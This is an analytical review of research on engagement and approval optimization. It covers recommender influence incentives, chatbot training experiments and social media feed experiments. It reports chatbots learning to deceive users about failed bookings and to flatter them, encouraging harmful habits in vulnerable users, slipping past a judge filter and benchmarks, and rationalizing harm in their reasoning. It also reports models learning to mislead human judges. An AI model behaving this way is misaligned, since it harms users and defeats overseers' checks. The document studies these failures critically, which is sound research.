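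| Policies that are at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person might have | No | Often permits only inaction |

Judging a system by the user's initial preferences does not even prevent it from influencing the user. In a third example, Derek longs to be a poet but would be miserable as one. A system that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise the more ordinary case of a user who becomes interested in politics independently of the feed. A feed tied to the user's old tastes would still show very little of it.

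A company could penalize influence instead of forbidding it. In their 2022 simulation, Carroll and colleagues trained a long-horizon system on the sum of three scores: one based on users' current tastes, one on their initial tastes, and one on the tastes they would have developed with a random feed, which stood in for having no recommender. The system's score by users' initial tastes rose from −0.08 to 6.21, while its engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but it is about 30 per cent and leaves engagement below that of the ordinary single-step system. A company whose revenue depends on engagement would probably not accept that loss voluntarily.

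The penalty also requires designers to know how people's tastes lead to their choices and to accept random posts as a neutral standard. It would penalize any departure from the reference tastes, even if a feed had helped someone discover a lasting interest in music. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the method may penalize harmless systems.

### What the number of users changes

The condition c < g × (H − 1) does not include the number of users. With a million viewers like the man in the two-day example, the feed would lose 2 million minutes on the first day and gain 4 million on the second, which is the same ratio as with one viewer. The incentive to change each user can therefore be as strong in a feed with one user as in a feed with a billion. Adding users also doesn't lengthen a single-round feed's horizon.

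More users make it easier to learn which changes in users increase the reward, partly because larger A/B tests can detect smaller shifts in taste. Kasirzadeh and Evans needed only five simulated users because they could restart each one and try again. A real person's tastes may change in a particular way only once, so a company has to learn from other people who have gone through something similar. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues outlines how to do this by combining many people's histories. The method assumes that people in the same state of mind have the same preferences and tend to change in the same ways. If people differ too much for this to hold, additional users will help less.

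A company could use the same data to prevent harm. In their 2022 experiment, Carroll and colleagues trained a model on 7,500 simulated histories of what users saw and chose, to predict how tastes would shift under an unreleased recommender. They then trained a penalized system entirely on the model's predictions. Its three scores summed to 15.52, compared with 16.05 for one trained directly on the simulated users. The model overestimated the unpenalized system's score, predicting 8.91 when the true score was 6.33, but it still ranked the penalized system higher. Carroll and colleagues expect that modeling real people would require a much larger and more varied dataset. Large companies are the most likely to have such data, so they are best placed both to exploit changes in taste and to detect them before a release.

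## Training experiments with simulated users and paid raters

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that chatbots tend to confirm what users already believe, and that raters sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one. This suggested that training on human judgments contributes to sycophancy. But a model could also learn it from pre-training text, and Williams and colleagues thought it unclear how much each source contributes. One way to test the effect of approval is to train a well-behaved model on it and see what changes.

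### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams and colleagues did this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already been through safety training. They had one language model write about 130,000 opening situations and another play the users. In each round of training, the chatbot held thousands of conversations, and the simulated user rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers used the probability that the rating model gave to each number to calculate a reward:

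reward = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

For example, if the simulated user was 70 per cent likely to give a 9 and 30 per cent likely to give a 6, the reward was 8.1. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs up, the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, and the rest as unrated. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization then trained the chatbot to make replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second group less likely. This method suits user feedback because it can learn from single rated replies instead of pairs. The new version of the chatbot held the next round of conversations, and the cycle repeated until the reward stopped rising.

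The experiments covered four kinds of conversation. In the therapy setting, users described a problem such as gambling, drinking or violence and hoped to be told they could continue. The chatbot learned to encourage them. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a gambling problem, was considering taking medicine from work and selling it to buy lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and told her how to avoid getting caught.

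In the booking setting, users asked for a flight, a hotel room, a restaurant table or event tickets, but the booking tool always failed. Users could not see the failure, and they gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, to act as if it had not yet tried to book, or to talk the user out of the trip.

In the third setting, users were unsure whether to try something risky for the first time, such as smoking or online gambling. The simulation assumed that users who went ahead would enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. This is an influence incentive, as in the two-day feed example, because the chatbot got higher ratings by changing what the user did next. In the fourth setting, users asked political questions that revealed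 their opinions. The chatbot already tended to agree with them, and after training it agreed with even the most extreme views.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. This surprised Williams and colleagues, because the method can only reinforce replies that the chatbot happens to produce, and at first nearly all of these were harmless. Small differences in approval between ordinary replies were apparently enough to start the process. The same thing happened with Google's Gemma-2 models. The largest of these has 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), more than three times as many as the Llama model. All of the models tested are much smaller than those behind the leading chatbots.

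The main experiments counted rewards over one or two turns of conversation. When Williams and colleagues tried up to ten, harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. They attribute this to unstable training and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long conversations improve. The theory of influence incentives gives some support to that expectation, but this experiment does not confirm it.

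### Singling out a small minority

Users of a therapy chatbot probably would not all reward it for encouraging a drug habit, so Williams and colleagues divided the simulated users into two groups. The chatbot could get good feedback from "gameable" users by harmful means, while the others gave higher ratings to sound advice. The chatbot had notes on each user from earlier conversations, and the notes on gameable users included traits such as being easily swayed by authority. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving the other users appropriate advice. It treated gameable users about as badly as it did when they made up a much larger share of users.

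The chatbot did not need to be told which users were gullible. In one variant, the groups differed only in that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. Williams and colleagues suspect that the explicit mention of gullibility had made it careful. In another variant, the two groups had identical notes and opening messages, so the chatbot had to work out from the conversation which kind of user it had. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent with the others.

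In their account of the work, Williams and colleagues argue that the absolute number of gameable examples probably matters more than their share of the training data, just as a model can learn about Paris even if Paris makes up less than 5 per cent of its training text. Suppose one person in 100,000 would reward a chatbot for encouraging a particular delusion. A company with 100,000 users has one such person, and a company with 100 million has a thousand. If each of them sends 100 messages a month and rates one in a thousand, the smaller company gets about one relevant rating every ten months and the larger one gets 100 a month. Only the larger company is likely to have enough ratings for training to pick up the pattern.

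But the chatbot must also be able to tell these people apart. Suppose a harmful reply earns a points more than a good reply from a gameable user and b points less from anyone else. If q is the probability that this user is gameable, given everything the chatbot has to go on, the harmful reply pays on average when

q > b / (a + b)

If a and b are equal, q has to exceed one half. When 2 per cent of users are gameable, the odds that a given user is gameable start at 1 to 49, so a clue has to be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among the rest. When one user in 100,000 is gameable, the clue has to be about 100,000 times as common. If such a clue exists, having more users can help a model discover it.

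In the experiment with a 2 per cent minority, the notes provided a nearly perfect clue. The variants with weaker clues used populations in which half the users were gameable, so the chatbot could be wrong more often and still do well. The experiments show that being in a small group doesn't protect users who are easy to recognize, but they didn't test how well a chatbot could find such a group from hints in ordinary conversation. Real chatbots can have long histories to draw on, and someone with an unusual delusion may well reveal it in his first message.

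### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent harmful behavior by mixing examples from two public safety datasets into every round of training, where they made up as much as three quarters of the training data. This slightly reduced harm in some settings but made little difference overall.

Before training, the researchers also tried removing conversations that another model, GPT-4o-mini, rated as harmful. They varied GPT-4o-mini's instructions, replaced its yes-or-no ratings with a five-point scale, and tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version worked reliably, and it failed in two ways.

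In the booking setting, the judge caught the false claims that a booking had gone through, and the chatbot stopped making them. It learned instead to steer people away from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A customer might never notice this steering, though he would eventually have discovered a false claim. The judge let many of these replies through, even though it could see the failed booking attempts and its instructions gave hiding an error as an example of deception.

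In the therapy and political settings, the judge recognized most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful. Suppose we score each reply from 0 to 10 for how much it encourages a bad habit, and the filter removes everything above 4. Among the remaining replies, those scoring 3 get better ratings than those scoring 1. Training on these ratings teaches the chatbot that more encouragement is better, and the data contains no examples that would teach it to stop at 4. In the therapy setting, the judge eventually rejected almost 100 per cent of conversations.

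GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024, and a better judge would probably catch more of the subtle steering. It might not prevent the second failure, because the judge was already rejecting harmful conversations there. A company that tracked how many conversations its filter rejected would have seen the number rise and could have stopped the training. It could also have run the judge on replies before users saw them, which would have blocked most of the harmful ones in these two settings.

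Another approach is to correct the training objective. Shapira and colleagues, who traced sycophancy to a bias in the ratings, propose a rule that the trained model may not agree with users more than the starting model did. Among the models that satisfy this rule, their method selects the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced, as measured by KL divergence. This should limit the loss of useful training, but it only works for behaviours that the company has thought to define and measure. For example, a limit on agreement wouldn't prevent a chatbot from pretending to have booked a hotel room.

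*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can solve the problem, and that developers should rely on telling models what not to do. It says that asking which of two answers is better combines many considerations into one choice, and that a preference for agreement with the user remains in the data because agreement looks so much like quality. The claim about preference data fits the earlier point that more ratings cannot remove a bias raters share, but it is too sweeping, since Shapira and colleagues found that reward models favoured agreement on only a minority of questions. The filtering experiments give little support to the proposed remedy, because using rejected conversations as negative examples had no clear advantage over discarding them.

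### What tests and reasoning traces missed

A company would normally test a model before releasing it, so Williams and colleagues ran their trained chatbots through public benchmarks. One benchmark from Sharma and colleagues measures whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a different one, and another measures whether it praises a poem or an argument more when the user claims to like it. A third measures toxic language. Most scores barely changed, even for chatbots trained only on gameable users. When only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the scores were the same as before training.

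In the therapy setting, the chatbots trained with extra safety data scored better on these tests but were about as harmful to the simulated users as those trained without it. A company that relied on the scores would have concluded that the extra data had worked.

The tests missed the problem largely because they did not resemble the conversations where it occurred. A quiz question does not show that the person asking is gullible, so it does not trigger the behaviour. When a reader suggested repeating the benchmarks with signs of gullibility included, the researchers expected much worse scores. But a company can add the right signs only if it knows which users its chatbot has learned to treat differently, and someone testing for gullibility would not think to mention a user's favourite colour.

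Some chatbots write out their reasoning before they reply, which might give the company another way to catch harmful behavior. Williams and colleagues asked a chatbot trained in the therapy setting to do this, although its training had not involved written reasoning. They gave it two versions of the same user, a restaurant owner three days off methamphetamine who feared losing his job if he couldn't stay awake. When the notes about him described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, it wrote that he needed the drug to keep his income and told him to take some. When the notes described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it wrote that a relapse would harm him and helped him look for alternatives.

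Explicit plans to exploit users were rare. The chatbot nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even when the researchers made this as difficult as possible. In one test, they specified that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die painfully if he took methamphetamine. The chatbot still reasoned that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right". Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, by analogy with people who construct elaborate arguments for what they already want to do. When the researchers asked the same chatbot whether recommending drug use is ever excusable, it said no.

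A monitor that searched the reasoning for bad intentions would therefore find mostly kind ones. But Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the written reasoning may not reflect how the chatbot arrived at its reply. They also had to prompt the chatbot for the motive behind each motive, because its explanations were otherwise vague. The elaborate justifications may partly be a product of that prompt.

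### How realistic the simulated users were

The experiments show that if users reward a harmful behaviour and the chatbot can tell which users will do so, their approval is enough for ordinary training to produce that behaviour in a previously well-behaved model, without anyone intending it. They can't show how often this happens in real products, because no real person gave feedback. The simulated users were language models told to take the user's point of view. In three of the four settings they were the same Llama model that the researchers were training, so the chatbot may have partly learned how to please Llama.

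Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, including a booking tool that never works and risky choices that reliably turn out enjoyable. They say they aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible conditions, and that a small minority of gameable users is enough to produce it. They expect such a minority because people like to have their views confirmed, rate advice before its consequences arrive, and often can't see what a chatbot has done on their behalf. A few may also reward harmful replies on purpose.

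This is a good answer to the objection that most people are more sensible than the simulated users, but it is less convincing about the feedback a company would actually receive. In the experiment, the most and least satisfied users always left a rating, and a reply's rating depended on little besides how the user felt about it. Real ratings are much sparser and noisier. If the minority's ratings are too few or too erratic, the model may never learn the pattern. Williams and colleagues did not test this with real people because they would have had to repeatedly release a chatbot that might encourage users to take drugs, which they considered too costly and possibly unethical. They pointed instead to a study that had used human judges.

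### Models that mislead human judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examines whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard training with a reward model, makes a model's answers more correct or only more convincing. Wen and colleagues trained one model to answer questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and another to write short programs.

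Human judges took no part in the training. For the questions, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on other people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests available, because a pilot study had found that people check code with a few simple tests. Afterwards, 35 experienced readers and 10 students of computing or electronics judged answers from before and after training, without being told which was which. They had 3 minutes for each question and 10 minutes for each program, and earned more when they were right.

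| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers that judges approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the answers were hardly more correct. After training, the question-answering model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones more often passed the tests that the judges wrote. One such program passed every test its judge tried but only 26.8 per cent of the full set, compared with 58.3 per cent for the program it replaced. The judges spent slightly longer on the programs written after training,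 so they had not become careless.

When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being correct, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the effect. But the readers had been poor judges from the start. Their error rate was already above 40 per cent, when guessing between the two possible answers would have given 50 per cent.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found a more serious problem. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the model was given only the first 482 or so during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, between 86 and 89 per cent of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models never received the passages. The model could seldom learn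 the right answer, and the reward models could not have recognized it, so training could improve only how plausible the argument sounded.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena rewards, but they used a newer model, gave the full passage to both it and the reward model, and instructed the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas it had stayed at about 50 in the original experiment. They then shortened the model's passages and withheld them from the reward model, as in the original experiment, but kept the other changes. Accuracy hardly improved, but it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result seems to depend on details of the model or its instructions as well as on access to the passages.

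Wen and colleagues said they left the information out deliberately, to imitate hurried human judges. Their critics answer that the paper never mentions the omission and that a developer would normally treat it as a bug. The critics tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human judges. The programming task had a milder version of the fault, with roughly a third of the problem descriptions cut short, and may be less affected.

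The critique does not dispute that the judges in the original study approved more wrong answers, but it changes the likely explanation. If a model cannot find the right answer and its judge cannot check it, training will teach the model to sound right. A model with access to the facts may find it easier to answer correctly. This also weakens the support that Williams and colleagues had drawn from the study. Carroll, who worked on both their paper and the critique, and his co-authors on the critique still accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They question how often ordinary training on paid raters' judgments leads a model to act on that incentive, and they regard feedback from users as importantly different.

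### Competing for an audience

Companies also use language models to write for people who are choosing between options, such as shoppers comparing two products. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches from real product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each of 1,024 items, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini chose between them while playing 20 different people. One method trained the model to be more likely to write the version that the majority preferred. A second method also trained it to predict what each of the 20 people thought of the two versions.

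El and Zou then compared each trained model with its untrained version on new items and used GPT-4o to check the outputs for false or harmful content. The table gives the figures for the second method, whose models on average persuaded more of the audience. A model no more persuasive than its untrained version would win 50 per cent of the comparisons.

| Task | Model | Contests won after training | False or misleading messages |
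|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Both models also produced more populist rhetoric in campaign statements and more encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts. They had instructions to stay truthful, but one pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention silicone, and one post changed the reported death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80.

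The abstract makes these results look more dramatic than they are. Its figure of 188.6 per cent more disinformation on social media is Qwen's rise from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent, and it doesn't mention that Llama's disinformation fell. It also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, though the two figures come from different training methods. In Qwen's sales pitches, misrepresentation rose by about 4 pitches in 1,024, which could easily be chance. The overall pattern is better evidence than any single figure. Harmful content rose in nine of the ten comparisons, and mostly rose again when El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, education and income instead of by biography.

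These changes appeared with an audience of only 20 and no commercial rival, so the incentive to mislead did not depend on having either many users or a competitor. Each model competed only against its own alternative drafts, in a single round of training, so the experiment does not test El and Zou's broader warning that competing companies could drive each other into a race to the bottom.

El and Zou note that real people might punish fabrication more than their simulated audience did, because real people can draw on outside knowledge. This probably depends on what the message is about. A customer who buys a watch case described as silicone can return it and leave a bad review if it turns out to be plastic, but someone who reads that a bombing killed 80 people, when the reports said at least 78, will probably never learn of the discrepancy.

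## Field experiments on engagement-ranked feeds

Social media feeds show how real people react to a system that a company has tuned on their behaviour, which the training experiments could not. They are also the longest-running case of such tuning at very large scale. Companies use A/B tests to see which changes raise engagement, and researchers have used the same method to measure how the feeds affect people.

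### A feed trained on watch time

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes the current approach at Kuaishou, a Chinese company whose short-video apps have 400 million daily users. X's feed scores a pool of candidate posts, but OneRec is a single model that generates its next recommendation much as a language model generates the next word. OneRec-V2 can learn directly from how long people watch, whereas the first version learned from a reward model that predicted users' reactions.

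Raw watch time would favour long videos, so the company compares each viewing with the same person's earlier viewings of videos of similar length. If a woman watches 40 seconds of a one-minute video, and 90 per cent of her earlier viewings of such videos lasted no longer than that, the viewing scores 0.9. In each batch of data, the company counts the highest-scoring quarter of viewings as +1 and a tap on "dislike" as −1, and leaves the rest out of training.

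When OneRec handled only a small share of the traffic, nearly all the recorded reactions were to videos that an older system had chosen. Once it handled 25 per cent, the team could train it on reactions to its own recommendations. They compared training with and without these reactions, using about the same number of examples in each case. With the older system's data, time spent in the main app rose by 0.165 per cent and comments fell by 5.0 per cent. When the data included reactions to OneRec's own recommendations, time spent rose by 0.227 per cent and comments rose by 6.4 per cent. Having more users therefore helped by supplying more relevant data as well as more data.

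In the final week-long test, OneRec-V2 increased time spent by 0.467 per cent in the main app and 0.741 per cent in a lighter version, compared with the first OneRec. If people spend an average of an hour a day in the apps, an increase of half a per cent is 18 seconds a day for each person, or 2 million hours a day across 400 million people.

The OneRec team also claim that real signals avoid reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in its reward model. This is plausible when the error is a high score for a video that people would skip, because a skipped video can't earn a long watch time. But the team did not measure reward hacking under either method, and they report no results from asking users whether they valued the extra time. A political rant can hold a man's attention and leave him angry, so real watch time doesn't show that he valued the video. The team's correction for video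 length shows that they knew a real signal could mislead.

The choice of training signal also affected how much each metric rose. In a direct comparison on the main app, training on watch time raised time spent by 0.299 per cent and comments by 0.9 per cent, while training on a reward model that combined several goals raised time spent by 0.269 per cent and comments by 15.5 per cent.

### What people click and what they say they want

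Ranking by watch time relies on revealed preferences, which are inferred from what people do. Stated preferences are what people say they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on Twitter a few months before it became X. For each of 806 users, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-ranked feed would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then judged both sets of tweets, mixed in random order.

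The chronological tweets are a useful comparison because they reflect each user's own choice of accounts. Without it, people can easily blame an algorithm for content that users sought out. Research on YouTube, for example, found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many people had previously thought that YouTube's recommendations led them there.

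The engagement-ranked tweets were more partisan than the chronological ones and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations. If such scores follow a bell curve, the average engagement-ranked tweet scored higher than about 59% of the chronological ones. Among political tweets, the engagement-ranked ones expressed more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Users also felt worse about their political opponents after reading the engagement-ranked tweets, by 0.17 standard deviations.

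When asked whether they wanted to see more tweets like the ones shown, users rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher overall than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the engaged-ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the chronological feed. Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that people spend more time on the engagement-ranked feed. So the ranking raised use while choosing political tweets that people said they wanted less. Epstein and colleagues' later comparison of X posts with users' values is consistent with this.

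This gap is good evidence that engagement is a flawed measure of what people want, but it doesn't show that the feed as a whole serves them badly. Some users may also have enjoyed political quarrels that they said they didn't want. Because users rated each tweet as they read it, the results are weak evidence of how they felt about their opponents a month later.

### Switching the algorithm off and on

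To look for lasting effects, researchers have to change people's feeds and wait. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment run in cooperation with Meta during the 2020 US election. Randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users got a chronological feed for three months, while others kept their usual feed. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. Those with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. Their political attitudes and their hostility to the other party did not detectably change.

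Of two related experiments on Facebook, one removed reshared posts and the other reduced the number of posts from like-minded sources. As Guess discussed in the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, neither changed political attitudes.

These experiments tested only what happened when people who had already used the algorithm, often for years, stopped using it, so they don't establish that the algorithm has little political effect. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of both starting and stopping. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users of X to keep to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. About 1,200 had been using the chronological feed beforehand, and about 3,800 the algorithmic one.

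Switching on the algorithm increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved political opinions 0.12 standard deviations to the right. For example, 25.2 per cent of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching off the algorithm had no significant effect on opinions, even though that part of the experiment had three times as many people, enough to detect smaller changes. Neither switch affected which party people supported or how hostile they felt towards the other party.

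Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. If the algorithm leads someone to follow a conservative activist, they will still see the activist's posts after switching to the chronological feed. Consistent with this, people who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists, and those who switched away did not unfollow them. After seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts in people's chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher for those who had switched the algorithm on than for those who had not. Removing the algorithm therefore doesn't undo its earlier influence, which would help explain the null result at Meta.

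Another possible explanation is that people who choose a chronological feed react differently to an algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, but acknowledge that they could not rule out differences in personality.

The experiment also does not isolate the effect of optimizing for engagement. Posts in X's algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, so the ranking clearly favoured popular posts. The algorithmic feed also showed more conservative posts and far fewer from news organizations. This tilt could have come from users' reactions or from something else in X's design, and the experiment does not separate the two. Gauthier and colleagues note that such effects depend on the preferences of a platform's owner. However, an earlier study they cite found a similar tilt when Twitter introduced its algorithm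 in 2016, under different ownership.

Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that the effects on opinions are small by the usual conventions, but that they appeared within seven weeks, whereas people have used algorithmic feeds for years (*X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, 2026). Years of use might not have a much larger effect, though. If the algorithm works mainly by getting people to follow new accounts, its influence should level off once they have found the accounts that suit them.

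### Moving hostile posts

Chronological and algorithmic feeds differ in many ways, and the effects of some differences may cancel out. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed only one aspect of the feed. They recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign and had them install a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and marked posts with at least four of them. The marked posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

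After three days without any changes, the extension spent a week moving these posts far down the feed for some people and inserting extra ones for others. People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of these changes to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility.

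The comparison suggests longer-lasting effects than the experiment can show, because the final survey took place the day after the intervention ended. The effects on emotion were probably brief. In short surveys within the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale, but the final survey found no significant difference in emotions.

A larger and much longer experiment has since tested alternative rankings. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a competition to design better feeds, used a browser extension to change what 9,386 desktop users saw on three platforms for six months around the same election. The organizers randomly assigned people to a control group or to one of five new rankings. Their summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, reports that the new rankings reduced polarization and did not reduce engagement.

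| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Algorithm off, Facebook and Instagram | Three months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm off, X | Seven weeks | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on, X | Seven weeks | Opinions moved right by 0.12 standard deviations; no change in hostility between parties |
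| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile posts, X | One week | Other party rated 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder |
| Prosocial Ranking Challenge | Five new rankings, three platforms | Six months | Less polarization |

These results are more consistent than they first appear. Opinions about current events seem easier to shift than party loyalty or hostility towards the other party. Where hostility did change, researchers had targeted the posts most likely to cause it, and the extension cut exposure to them by 91 per cent in one of the two groups. Longer experiments don't necessarily produce larger effects, since researchers found an effect in the one-week experiment but none in the three-month one. The change to the feed and what people had already seen mattered more than the length of the experiment.

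### One person's feed or everyone's

All of these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people while the rest of the platform carried on as before. They therefore could not measure effects that work through everyone at once. Suppose a person's hostility towards the other party depends partly on her own feed and partly on what everyone else's feeds have done to the posts that people write:

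hostility = baseline + a × T + b × s

A trial compares users who have an engagement-ranked feed with users who don't, while the share of all users who have one is the same for both groups. It therefore measures only the effect of a user's own feed, and misses the effect of other users having the ranking too. If the first effect raises hostility by 2 points and giving everyone the ranking adds another 5 through the second, the trial would measure 2 points when the full effect is 7. The trial could also overstate the full effect, because the second effect is negative if the ranking encourages better posts.

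The second term matters because publishers write for their audience as a whole. Suppose an angry headline gains a newspaper 20 per cent more clicks from readers with engagement-ranked feeds but loses it 5 per cent of clicks from everyone else. The angry headline pays when

0.20 × s > 0.05 × (1 − s)

which means when more than a fifth of readers have such feeds. Below that share, the newspaper keeps its sober headlines. Above it, everyone gets the angry ones, including people who have never used an engagement-ranked feed. This is a way for harm to each user to rise with the number of users even if the algorithm itself stays the same.

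Facebook's history suggests that publishers do respond like this. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would rank its feed to encourage "meaningful social interactions", such as conversations between friends, over passive viewing. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. In 2021, a former employee, Frances Haugen, gave the *Wall Street Journal* and others internal documents describing how this had worked. At one stage the formula counted an emoji reaction, including an angry face, as five likes. Facebook's own researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it spread further. One Polish party reportedly told the company that the negative share of its posts had risen from about half to 80 per cent.

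Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing since long before it existed. The documents are also weaker evidence than an experiment, because there was no version of Facebook without the change to compare against, and a party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its own choices. But if the party's account is right, even Polish users with chronological feeds would have seen more negative posts. A trial comparing the two types of feed would have missed this effect, since both groups would have seen the party's more negative posts.

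The Twitter comparison has the same limitation. Milli and colleagues point out that the algorithm also partly shapes the chronological feed, by rewarding some kinds of tweets and suggesting accounts to follow. Their figures may therefore understate the algorithm's long-run effect.

Kuaishou's tests suggest another possible network-wide effect. When the OneRec team let the new model handle every request from 1 per cent of traffic, comments on the main app rose by 29 per cent, but views of new videos with little viewing history fell by 45 per cent. Creators would barely notice the loss of views from so small a group. If the new model served every user, people posting new videos might lose much of their first audience, and some might give up or copy whatever was already popular. The team call the fall in views a critical challenge, but a test this small cannot show how creators would respond.

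Some researchers have paid people to leave a platform, which removes both the ranking and the posts written to suit it. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarized. This is consistent with a large b, but leaving also gives people time for other things and cuts them off from news and friends, so the result can't be credited to the ranking alone. Changing the feed for whole countries or closely connected communities would be a better test, but only the platforms could easily run it. Tucker and Allen (2025) observe in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* that platforms rarely cooperate even with ordinary experiments.

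Both of the usual readings of this research are reasonable. Careful experiments with thousands of people have found small or undetectable effects on individuals' attitudes, which supports the view that critics exaggerate the power of feeds. Those who are more worried can point to the gap between what people click and what they say they want. They can also point to influences that such experiments cannot detect, though these could be small or large.

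### Ranking by what people say they want

If engagement doesn't match what people want, a company could ask users what they want to see and rank posts by their answers. Milli and colleagues simulated such a feed with the roughly twenty tweets that each user had judged. They gave a tweet 1 point if the user wanted to see more like it, −1 if the user did not, and 0 if the user was indifferent, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked ones, and left readers happier.

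But the feed achieved this mostly by showing fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents were about as common as before. People apparently want less hostility towards their own side, but not necessarily less hostility overall. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from those produced by the engagement feed.

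When several tweets had the same score, Milli and colleagues broke the tie in favour of those without hostility to the reader's opponents, instead of at random. This small change greatly reduced hostile content without giving readers more from their own side. But it relies on the designer's judgment that hostility is bad, so the feed no longer depends only on what users want.

Nobody used either feed, so the simulation can't show whether people would have stayed on Twitter. It also chose from a very small pool of posts, about half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. A real platform would have far more civil posts from opponents, but far fewer stated preferences, because users seldom answer surveys or press the buttons that control their feeds. It would have to predict most preferences from behaviour.

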